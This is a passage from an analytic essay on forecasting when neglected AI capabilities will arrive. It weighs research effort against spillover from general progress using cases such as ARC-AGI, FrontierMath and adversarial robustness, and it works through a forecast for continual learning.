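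Scores on Chollet's own test offer a partial check. In a 2020 competition with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. The best score had risen to only about 33% by June 2024, when Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize with more than $1 million in prize money. By the end of that year, 1,430 teams had entered and the best score had reached 55.5%, a larger gain in six months of the new competition than in the previous four years.

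This supports the idea that progress on a neglected problem can come quickly once it gets attention, but it gives less support to Chollet's complaint about language models. Several of the best entries in 2024 used language models, either having them write candidate programs for each puzzle or training them further on the puzzle's own examples. Competitors in 2020 didn't have models of that quality. The money may have attracted people to a problem that general progress had just made easier.

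In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which was not a competition entry, scored 75.7% on a separate hidden set of puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length by reinforcement learning, mainly for other purposes, but the training data included part of the public ARC puzzles, so it is hard to say how much of the score was due to general progress. When the ARC Prize released a harder version of the test in March 2025, leading models at first scored only a few per cent. This suggests that o3's skill was narrower than its score made it seem.

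Estimating what would have happened if the field had spent less on language models would require knowing how many people worked on other approaches each year and how well they were doing. If a hundred researchers had stayed with another approach and improved steadily, Chollet's claim would look strong. The competition's results can't provide this evidence, because entrants could use any approach and many chose language models.

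### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems when FrontierMath appeared in November 2024. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, according to the survey of forecasts for that year.

The rise was steep, but mathematics was already getting a lot of attention before it, because computers can check the answers. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, two months before FrontierMath appeared, and had trained it heavily on problems of this kind. OpenAI had also paid to have FrontierMath created and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which became widely known only in January 2025. FrontierMath therefore appeared during a large effort that it had not started.

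This case lacks the comparison that the Go case has. Effort was high throughout and rose by an unknown amount, so the scores can't show how doubling it would affect progress. The case does show that heavy attention and fast progress can occur together on problems that seemed very hard, which a forecaster could not have assumed.

General capability is the rival explanation here too, since models were improving at many tasks in the same year. Scores also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3 in December 2024, but Epoch AI measured about 10% when it tested the version released the following April. The two tests used different versions of the model, different amounts of computing power and different sets of problems. A forecaster who treated the two scores as points on one trend would conclude that performance had declined.

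Comparing mathematics with a subject where answers are as easy to check but which has received less research effort would help show how much the effort mattered. If companies had put little effort into getting models to design electrical circuits, for example, and models had improved there just as fast, the effort on mathematics would look less important. Without that comparison, the pace at which FrontierMath scores have risen is mostly evidence about reasoning models in general.

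### Adversarial robustness

Image classifiers are the best-known example of slow progress despite heavy research attention. In 2013, researchers found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mistake one object for another. The ability to resist such changes, called adversarial robustness, soon became one of the most popular subjects in machine learning. Security researcher Nicholas Carlini's running list of papers on it contains thousands of entries.

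The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and lets an attacker change the brightness of each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. In 2017, Madry and colleagues introduced a defence that trains the classifier on images an attacker has altered. Stronger attacks later reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 44%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74%. The error rate therefore fell by a little more than half in seven years, from 56% to 26%. On unaltered images, accuracy was already close to 100%.

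If the total number of papers grew thirtyfold over those seven years, which is only a guess, then five doublings of published work roughly halved the error. That is a small improvement for so much work by the standards of this field, and a reason to doubt that adding researchers will solve every problem.

However, counting papers exaggerates the useful effort. Many papers describe new attacks, which help with testing but don't make a classifier more robust. Others describe defences that didn't work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year. Seven relied on making the attacker's calculations harder without removing the weakness, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. For several years, then, much of the work on defences gave later researchers little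 they could use, apart from showing what to avoid.

Researchers may also have been short of computing power. Most of this research took place at universities, and many of the later gains came from larger models and from training on millions of artificially generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a curve relating robustness to computing power, which predicts slow improvement up to a limit of about 90%, with far more computing power needed to get there than is practical. People also reach only about 90% on the altered images, because some of the changes make the picture look like something else. If about 90% is the best achievable score, classifiers in 2024 had covered almost two-thirds of the distance to it from 44%, which is somewhat better progress than it first appears.

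The problem may simply be hard. A forecaster in 2017 could not have known this from the number of papers, but by 2020 published defences had failed repeatedly, which was strong evidence for it. Because so much effort had already failed, the log-uniform prior would have given a low yearly chance of a solution, which roughly matches what happened.

### What four cases can show

Selective memory makes surges of attention look more common than they are, and it also makes extra effort look more successful. Suppose researchers put ten times the usual effort into each of 40 neglected problems and solved 10 of them within five years. If later writers remember 8 of the successes but only 3 of the 30 failures, the success rate will appear to be 73% (8 of 11) when it was actually 25% (10 of 40).

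Including adversarial robustness partly corrects for the bias toward famous successes, because people remember it as a failure. But it is famous for failing, so it is as unrepresentative in its own way as Go. The four cases also differ in far too many ways to estimate the parallelisation penalty from them.

Another weakness is that nobody measured attention at the time. Most of what we know about the staff who built AlphaGo comes from one paper's author list, and we know how many teams competed on the ARC puzzles but little about how many hours they worked. In each case, we have to estimate the effort after learning the result, which makes it tempting to find a large effort behind every success.

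Heavy effort doesn't guarantee quick progress, as robustness research shows. A long history of slow progress by a few people doesn't mean a problem is far from solved, since within a few years Go programs went from needing a head start against professionals to beating one of the world's best. In both Go and ARC-AGI, the jump came when more attention coincided with a better general method. So a forecaster who sees more researchers start working on a neglected capability should ask whether a method from another field has recently become good enough to use on it.

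A better test would start from a list of capabilities written down before the results were known. The expert survey contains such a list. Its 32 tasks were described in almost the same words in 2022 and 2023, and many date from 2016. A researcher could count the papers on each task by year and check whether tasks that gained attention were achieved sooner than respondents had predicted.

So far, the survey shows only how opinions have changed. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks between 2022 and 2023 and later for the other 11. In one half of the sample, the date for a bestselling novel or story moved about six years earlier, while the date for working out the physical laws of a virtual world moved about three and a half years later, though the second change could be due to chance. Language models attracted enormous attention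 between the two surveys, so we would expect this pattern if researchers thought that effort and results were concentrated in language. Checking whether they were right would require counts of effort on each task.

Until someone does this work, the forecaster should run the calculation with several values of $\lambda$. A reasonable range is from 0.4, which is close to the survey's figure, to 1. For the team of 1,000 in the earlier example, the wait for an even chance then ranges from 9 to about 24 years. The evidence on returns to effort isn't good enough to support a decision that depends on where in that range the wait falls.

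## Whether general progress delivers a neglected capability

In both Go and ARC-AGI, scores jumped when extra attention coincided with a better general method. In the extreme case, the general method is enough by itself, and a capability arrives entirely through spillover, without anyone having worked on it. If contract drafting were such a capability, counts of papers on it would be nearly useless for predicting when AI systems will draft good contracts, and a forecaster would do better to predict general progress.

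The main reason to think general progress might deliver a neglected capability is that scores on very different benchmarks rise together. In August 2026, Epoch AI offered two explanations. One is a common factor, a general ability somewhat like IQ in people, which improves a model's performance at everything. The other is that companies work on many abilities separately but at the same time, for instance by buying training data for each, because they want every new model to look better in all areas.

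If a common factor underlies a model's abilities, neglecting one of them matters little. The next model will draft better contracts even if no company has trained it on contracts, and the arrival date depends on how fast the common factor rises. If companies have to improve each ability separately, contract drafting will improve only when someone pays for it.

The history of AI has examples of both, as Epoch AI pointed out in its earlier analysis of benchmark scores. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next piece of text, mostly on web pages, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Both explanations are probably partly true today, so a forecaster needs to estimate how much of a particular capability's improvement comes from general progress.

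### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. When it grouped the benchmarks by subject, such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, the median was 0.79 for pairs within a subject and 0.68 for pairs from different subjects. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

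Separate work on each capability could produce the same correlations. Suppose a company has one team for mathematics and one for law, and the teams share nothing. Its four successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics and 10, 15, 30 and 45 in law. The rank correlation is 1, although neither team helped the other. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models show higher correlations because old models do worse than new ones at almost everything. Some pairs of benchmarks also have only a few models in common.

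Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The median correlation between a benchmark and the index was 0.90, but the lowest was 0.46. A neglected capability could easily resemble the benchmark with the lowest correlation more than the typical one.

### General capability and a developer's focus

Principal component analysis is a way to find out how many separate dimensions a table of scores contains. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most. Each later component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. If one ability determined every score, the first component would account for nearly all the variation.

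The first principal component accounts for about half of the variation in Epoch AI's benchmark scores. Its main weights are all positive and lie between 0.19 and 0.30, on tests that range from science questions to programming, so it is close to a plain average of the scores. Epoch AI reasonably calls it general capability. But Epoch AI had to fill gaps in the table using the scores of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

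The second component, which is only borderline significant, is the difference described earlier between Claude and other models. It has positive weights on simulated office work and computer use, and negative weights on video, other visual tests and the hardest mathematics. Claude models had the five highest scores on it, and OpenAI models had the five lowest.

This pattern is slight evidence that developers work on capabilities separately, because it would not exist if they could raise only a common factor. It also gives forecasters another sign of what a company has been working on, one that is harder to hide than a job advertisement because it comes from test results. But the pattern could have other causes, such as differences in the initial training text.

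This method cannot detect a capability that every developer neglects. Components describe differences between models, so if all models are equally bad at negotiating, negotiation adds nothing to any component. Such a capability probably also has no benchmark in the table. The published correlations come from capabilities that someone chose to test, so they probably overstate how well neglected capabilities keep up with general progress.

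The common factor may also be getting weaker. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, and found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with typically 40% to 60% for human intelligence tests. The 90% figure is higher than Epoch AI's, probably because the five tests are more alike. Krakauer then grouped models by release date, using four of the tests. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Krakauer acknowledges that the drop could be due to chance, because the later group has only four models.

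Krakauer also distinguishes a general factor that only summarises correlated scores from one that causes them. Shared training data, or the fact that later models are better, could produce a factor that summarises the scores without causing them.

A 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index replaces the single score with four, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. Most people solve the abstract puzzles easily but do little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single score can rank people and models together. Using four scores also predicts missing results better than using one. But only about 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a result, and the calculation needed added assumptions about how human groups and successive models should rank to produce a single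 set of abilities. A forecaster can use such an index to ask which of the four abilities a neglected capability depends on most.

### Tests far from the training data

A more direct approach is to test models on tasks that companies had little reason to train them on. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) contains 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and the model must find the single best move in each. Epoch AI keeps the game, the prompts and the models' answers secret so that developers can't prepare. It reports that models have still improved at the puzzles, which is hard to explain unless work on other tasks helped. But the game resembles one that models know, so the result shows little more than that ability can transfer to a similar task.

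MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, tests whether a model can rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. On the public leaderboard, models write each program in a mainstream language, usually Go, and again in Ada, for which much less code is available. Models do nearly as well in rare languages as in common ones. Epoch AI thinks models probably saw the original code of many of these programs in training, but it found that they succeeded on some programs they did not seem to have memorised and failed on some they did. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for their success.

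*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models further from the usual training data, using 80 short programming problems in five deliberately strange languages, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. Public collections of code in these languages are 340 to more than 60,000 times rarer than those in Python. The best models solved every problem in Python but no more than about 11% in any of the strange languages.

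Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) cast doubt on this apparently clear failure of transfer in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They let models work as agents, with files to edit and unlimited chances to run their code. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages. In Brainfuck, it often wrote Python programs that produced the Brainfuck code. When the researchers forbade this, it solved 29 Brainfuck problems instead of 79.

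GPT-5.4 turned an unfamiliar task into one its developer had trained it on heavily. A neglected capability may arrive the same way if a model can restate the work as programming and check the result by running the code. Contract drafting offers less opportunity for this, because no program can test a contract.

Spillover also varied widely between models. The six agents in the experiment scored within 7 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, but their average scores in the strange languages ranged from 11% to nearly 100%. Written advice about the Python approach barely helped the weaker agents, but giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a small library of working helper code raised the number of Brainfuck problems it solved from 12 to 64. Some neglected capabilities may therefore depend mostly on general progress but still require a small targeted effort.

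### Training on one subject and testing on others

If reinforcement learning in one subject improves a model in many others, heavy spending on programming and mathematics will help neglected capabilities too. Researchers have tested for such transfer in open-weight models.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two such models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse, so spillover can be negative. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training raised its programming scores but did not help on every other kind of task. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training makes a model favour the strategies that worked on the training problems. This would improve its performance on new tasks that need those strategies and worsen it on tasks that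 need strategies the model now uses less.

Transfer is also uneven between subjects. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates minimum levels of accuracy that should hold on new problems. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in every other subject, but training on other subjects barely raised the minimum for mathematics or even lowered it. SQL, a language for searching databases, was the most isolated subject. According to *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a review of training environments, transfer is strong for mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text used for initial training, and minimal for subjects that are rare in that text, such as abstract logic. This suggests that general progress may do less for neglected capabilities that people have also written little about.

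Transfer within a subject seems much more reliable. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a large open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 programming tasks. It improved on all six programming benchmarks they tested. On one, which involves building complete systems over hours, its successes rose from 1 in 20 to 5 in 20, although none of the training tasks were that long. The trained model was better at meeting every stated requirement, testing its work and leaving existing functions intact.

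Such habits could also be useful in an office, but the experiment tested only programming. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work by their group in which training on office tasks, with no programming, raised a score on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, from 20.5% to 26.3%. All three researchers work at Surge AI, which built the programming tasks and benefits if those tasks appear valuable.

### Converting a lag into a delay

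A simple model combines general progress with targeted work. Let $G$ be a general capability index and $C$ the level of one capability on the same scale:

$$C(t) = \ell\,G(t) + T(t)$$

The loading $\ell$ is the number of points that the capability gains when general capability rises by one point. $T$ is the gain from work aimed at the capability itself. If general capability rises by $g$ points a year and targeted work adds $\tau$ points a year, the capability rises each year by

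$$r = \ell g + \tau$$

A loading near 1 corresponds to a common factor, and one near 0 to separate work. The fraction of progress from spillover is $\ell g/r$.

Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year and a neglected ability is 10 points behind. If the ability rises at the same rate, it is eight months behind. If it rises by only 6 points a year, it needs 20 months to reach today's general level, and by then the general level has risen by 25 points.

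The delay is longer still if the capability requires a level that no model has reached in any subject. Let $K$ be the number of points by which general capability is below that level, and $L$ the lag of the neglected ability. The neglected ability then reaches the required level later than general capability by

$$\text{delay} = \frac{K+L}{r} - \frac{K}{g}$$

For a required level 30 points above today's general capability, which the index will reach in two years, the results are:

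| Loading | Targeted gain per year | Total gain per year | Time to reach today's general level | Delay at the required level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 0.4 | 3 | 9 | 13 months | 2.4 years |
| 0.4 | 0 | 6 | 20 months | 4.7 years |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 40 months | 11.3 years |

Today's lag is the same in every row, so its size alone is a poor guide to the delay. A forecaster also needs to know how fast the ability itself is improving, which requires scores from at least two dates and preferably more.

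METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives real figures for such a conversion. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In data up to about March 2025, the best horizons for science questions, mathematics and programming were between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were about 50 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling, which matches METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind.

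Tesla's self-driving system, by contrast, took about 20 months for each doubling. At that rate, computer use would have taken more than nine years to close the same 50-fold gap.

METR calls the result for any single benchmark fairly noisy, and its data included too few abilities with very short horizons to show whether such abilities generally catch up. In a more recent version of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Both explanations fit the growth in computer-use ability, because companies also buy training environments for it.

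A forecaster who can't tell whether the loading is high or low can average over both cases. Take the earlier capability with a stock of 1,000 researcher-years, a flow of 200 a year and an upper bound of 100,000, which has a 24% chance of arriving within ten years from its own research. Suppose there is a 40% probability that the loading is high, in which case the chance of arrival is 80%. The overall chance is then

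$$0.4 \times 80\% + 0.6 \times 24\% = 46\%$$

Doubling the research effort to 400 a year would raise the 24% to 35%, but it would raise the overall chance only to 53%. More attention still improves the overall chance, but by less than it would without spillover.

### Telling the two explanations apart

As one test, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark for something unusual, which models have not seen in training, and checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Tests that leading models do badly on also get the most attention, which makes failures of transfer seem more common than they are.

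A forecaster could also test this using measurements of research attention. For, say, 30 capabilities with benchmarks, they could calculate how much faster or slower each has improved than general capability would predict, then compare those differences with the attention each received. If the capabilities that got more attention improved much faster than predicted, separate work on each capability is important. If attention made no difference, a common factor is the better explanation. Because researchers also move to subjects that are already improving, the forecaster has to measure attention from before the period in which they measure progress.

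A change at a single company would be better evidence. Suppose one company starts buying training environments for contract drafting and its rivals do not. Over the next year, its models gain 12 points on a contract benchmark and the rivals' models gain 4, although all of them improve equally in general capability. General progress accounts for about 4 of the 12 points and targeted work for the other 8. This estimate would be wrong if a rival had secretly been training on contracts, so the forecaster should check for signs of such training, such as job advertisements.

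A fall in investment would also help to show whether broad improvement comes from separate work on each subject or from a common factor. If it comes from separate work, Epoch AI expects it to continue only as long as companies can afford to pay for progress in every subject. If spending fell, the abilities that companies cut first should stall while the ones they kept funding continued to improve. With a common factor, all of them would slow down together.

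### Capabilities least likely to benefit

Training a model on easily scored subjects also improves its performance on work that is hard to score, but the benefit is limited. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on mathematics, with answers scored by an automatic checker. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, with answers scored by a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. On a test of conversation, the original model scored 4%, the copy trained on mathematics 30% and the copy trained on conversation 61%.

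Mathematics training therefore produced about 45% of the gain from direct training. On a second conversation test, the figure was about 71%. But a similar model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers scored only 30% on the first test, so more training of that kind did not close the gap. Conversation training, in contrast, helped mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. The copy trained on conversation scored 79.2% on a mathematics test, against 79.8% for the copy trained on mathematics.

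The experiment suggests that contract drafting has a moderate loading and needs some targeted work. It may overstate the spillover, because a language model judged the conversations, and scoring well with such a judge is easier than writing a contract that protects the client. The experiment's models were also far smaller than the leading ones. Epoch AI thinks the largest models may now be improving at hard-to-score tasks nearly as fast as at others, but regards the question as open.

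Physical skill is probably less connected to general progress, although there is little evidence. Tesla's driving system is the only example of physical work in METR's comparison, and METR's figures for it measure how long it drives between failures instead of how long a task it can complete. General models could still take over the parts of physical work that involve only seeing and advising. Epoch AI gives the example of talking a less-skilled technician through repairing a factory machine, which it thinks would be valuable but does not yet seem within reach.

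General progress may help learning from experience least of all. In Epoch AI's EBR-bench, models play a long, complicated board game many times. They play reasonably well from the start but have improved little, if at all, from one game to the next. General progress can raise a model's score in the first game without making it better at learning from experience.

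## A worked forecast for learning from experience after deployment

Continual learning is researchers' term for learning from experience after deployment. It suits a complete worked forecast because well-informed people disagree about when it will arrive and whether it matters, and because companies have only recently begun visible work on it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AGI later than many of his guests do, and gives models' inability to learn from experience after deployment as a main reason. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a LessWrong post, quotes him calling this "a huge bottleneck". He thinks large companies get little humanlike work out of language models because the models lack basic abilities of this kind, not because managers are slow. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (mid-2025), he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn office work on the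 job as easily as people do. In *What are we scaling?* (December 2025), he expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) also argues from what companies buy. He points to the many firms that build training environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. If a system that learns like a person were close, he says, nobody would need to teach models these skills in advance. The argument has some force, but a company that expects such a system in four years still needs a product to sell next year. Its purchases are therefore weak evidence about anything beyond the next year or two.

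*Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. In April 2026 he had listed continual learning among the problems that researchers must solve first, so his date implies that they will solve it by 2029. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel in a February 2026 interview that he doubts continual learning is necessary, though he concedes that nobody knows yet. Amodei has also suggested that developers might keep AI systems safe by leaving the ability out, perhaps under an international treaty. In that case continual learning could be feasible for years before it arrived.

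### A test for arrival

"Learns on the job" is too vague to forecast. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, offer a measure that can make it precise. They run a system through a series of related problems, then run the same system on each problem with no memory of the others. If $\bar r_e$ is the average score with experience, $\bar r_0$ the average without it and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible score, the gain is

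$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_e-\bar r_0}{r_{\max}-\bar r_0}$$

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 70 with it has a gain of 50%. A new model that scores 70 in both cases has a gain of zero, although it performs better on its first day.

For this forecast, continual learning arrives when a released system passes the following test. The system does ten kinds of office work that its developer didn't train it on, for three months each. It may keep notes, search its old records or retrain itself automatically, but no engineer may step in. Its gain on fresh problems must reach 50% in at least eight of the ten kinds of work, and its score must rise in the third month as well as the first.

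The 50% mark and the rule that any method of learning counts are both choices. Requiring the model's weights to change would exclude a system that learns only by keeping notes, and would make the forecast date later.

### What present systems can do

Asawa and colleagues built six series of problems, including work on an unfamiliar program, disease forecasting and poker-like strategy. In one series, the system answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure labels, and scores higher if it uses fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes, so part of what the system has learned becomes wrong. Models often kept relying on mistaken early conclusions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

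The best gain was 25.4%, half of what the arrival test requires. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved it by keeping the whole history in its context, which is the text a model can draw on at one time. The same model gained 18.2% when it had to maintain its own notepad. A more elaborate memory system, ACE, gained 8.6% and cost more than any other system tested.

Epoch AI's board game gave a bleaker result at first. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published in July, three leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers. An experienced human player reached 20 of the 21 objectives. The game punishes careless play with "fatigue", which shortens each day. The expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, random play took 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1. The models also tried few different decks of cards,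 though most of their playthroughs existed for experimenting. A strategy guide written by an expert added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor note-taking was not the whole problem. (A more detailed guide later helped more.)

Within three months, however, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a list of that researcher's reports. It exploited one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game instead of the discovery of a single trick.

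The better evidence of learning comes from Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which gives a model either ten playthroughs or two and compares the best of the final two scores. In July, the extra practice made no difference or lowered scores. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from it in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. If we assume Opus 5.5 reached nine objectives without the practice, five more would be a gain of 56%.

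An outside audit in July had concluded that the setup probably understated what models could learn, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it may still do so. Changing how much text GPT-5.5 could accumulate before condensing it moved its score by 13 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, which is as much as most models gain from practice.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) reports faster progress. Agents get at least 12 hours and regular feedback on each of its 134 tasks, and average scores rise along a smooth S-shaped curve. Among models released since September 2025, learning speed doubled about every three months. But the curve uses each agent's best score so far, which cannot fall, and part of the rise comes from having more time to work on the same problem. Some of it must be learning, though, because an agent with continuous experience beats one that keeps starting again.

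ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra solved levels of unfamiliar game environments with fewer actions than the human baseline. But all these tests last hours or days, and none shows a system still improving at a job in its third month.

### How much effort goes to continual learning

Many academic papers study learning from experience, but often in systems very different from deployed language models. *A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks* (2025) concerns agents that navigate video games. *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2026) presents a test based on the online game Agar.io. Much of this research is about catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on new material loses what it learned before. A solution would help, but a method that works for a small game-playing network may fail for a model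 thousands of times larger.

The share is slightly higher among benchmarks. EBR-bench is one of the 59 tests in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, or 1.7%. That share reflects what one research organisation finds interesting, so it is weak evidence of what companies pay for.

The clearest company project is at Google. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that two Google researchers presented in October 2026. While in use, the model holds new information in a fast, short-term memory. On a schedule, it stops taking input, moves that information into new, slow-changing parameters, and then trains on practice examples it generated. In Google's tests, a model learned several new languages in turn with almost no loss on the earlier ones. The method follows two related designs, Titans and Hope, so the work has gone on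 for about two years. It is still research, and there is no sign that Google has put it into a product.

New companies are also working on the problem. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, which has 18 staff, has raised $45 million for a platform that retrains open models on feedback from their users. One customer, Harvey, uses it to teach models about analysing contracts. The reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously, and in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* he calls forgetting "totally curable". Devotion AI Labs leaves the main model unchanged and trains a second model, which adds what it has learned about a client's business to each prompt. Its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, told Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) that the obstacle lies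 mainly in how people design and deploy AI systems, and is not necessarily a fundamental limit. Founders benefit from calling their problem solvable, so the funding they raise is better evidence than their statements.

Turning this into a total takes several guesses. OpenAI's R&D computing is projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026. Anthropic's R&D computing comes to a similar amount if about two-thirds of its spending went to R&D all year and its fourth-quarter spending matched the third quarter's. The total also includes an assumed $32 billion to cover Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and research salaries at all five companies.

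| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications per year | 258,000 | Measured, for 2024 |
| Share on continual learning | 0.5% | Assumed |
| Share of those useful for deployed language models | 30% | Assumed |
| Public research | $60 million | Inferred, at an assumed $150,000 per paper |
| Start-ups | $90 million | Inferred from one measured sum of $45 million; four such firms and two years of spending are assumed |
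| R&D budgets of five leading companies | $70 billion | Partly inferred, partly assumed |
| Share of those budgets on continual learning | 0.5% | Assumed |
| Company research | $350 million | Inferred |
| Total effort in 2026 | $500 million | Inferred |
| Past growth of effort | Doubled every year | Assumed |
| Parallelisation exponent $\lambda$ | 0.7 | Assumed, from the middle of the range 0.4 to 1 |
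| Upper bound on the effort needed | $100 billion at the 2026 rate | Assumed |

Only three numbers in the table are based on direct measurement or a company's own figures, and none of them is about the share of effort a large company devotes to continual learning.

### Three attention paths

It is convenient to count work in units of what researchers got done in 2026. The upper bound is then 200 units. If effort doubled every year, the previous year's spending was half as large, and with $\lambda = 0.7$ it produced $0.5^{0.7} = 0.62$ units. Adding up all earlier years gives the stock:

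$$S = 1 + 0.62 + 0.38 + \dots = 2.6$$

On the continuation path, spending grows by 30% a year until 2031 and then levels off. On the surge path, it doubles in each of the next three years and then stays at $4 billion. On the stagnation path, it remains at $500 million. The surge is affordable because the companies' share of the spending would be about 4% of their current research budgets.

The invented comparison group from the contract-drafting example gives probabilities of 65% for continuation, 15% for a surge and 20% for stagnation. Google's series of methods, the new start-ups and a new benchmark all make a surge more likely here. If we assume that such signs are three times as common before a surge as otherwise, the probabilities become 50%, 35% and 15%.

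On the continuation path, researchers do 9.0 units of work by the end of 2031, which brings the total to 11.6. The log-uniform formula then gives

$$P = \frac{\ln(11.6/2.6)}{\ln(200/2.6)} = \frac{1.49}{4.34} = 34\%$$

The same calculation for each path and date gives the following chances, all of them inferred from the assumptions above.

| Path | Probability | Spending in 2031 | Work by end of 2031 | Work by end of 2036 | Chance by end of 2031 | Chance by end of 2036 |
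|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 50% | $1.9 billion | 9.0 | 21.5 | 34% | 51% |
| Surge | 35% | $4 billion | 17.1 | 38.6 | 47% | 64% |
| Stagnation | 15% | $0.5 billion | 5.0 | 10.0 | 25% | 36% |
| Weighted average | | | | | 37% | 53% |

In 2031, spending is eight times as high on the surge path as on the stagnation path, but the chance of success by then is less than twice as high. The parallelisation penalty offsets part of the difference in spending, and the logarithm offsets much of the rest.

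### Adding longer contexts and external memory

General progress could also deliver continual learning, if models become so good at using long contexts and well-organised records that they never need to change internally. Asawa and colleagues found that a plain record of everything that had happened beat the special memory systems, which supports this possibility. OpenAI has also begun adding external memory. Its *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature that lets the model look up earlier messages and test results even if its notes left them out.

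Patel objects that context cannot grow far enough. TBPN Digest's *why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025) summarises his reasoning that the computation needed for a transformer's attention mechanism, which compares each token (piece of text) with the others, rises with the square of the text's length. Increasing the context from 2 million tokens to 1 billion makes it 500 times longer and requires 250,000 times as many comparisons. More efficient designs and searchable records can avoid much of this computation, but the system then has to determine what to search for.

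The experiments gave different results on how much a longer context helps. In EdgeBench, longer contexts improved retention. On EBR-bench, four of five models did better when they condensed their history at 250,000 tokens than when they let it fill most of their context, and only Claude Fable 5 clearly benefited from the longer history. Models with greater general ability don't reliably learn more either. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Opus 4.7 has a gain below 0.2, while the smaller Sonnet 4.6 has 0.241.

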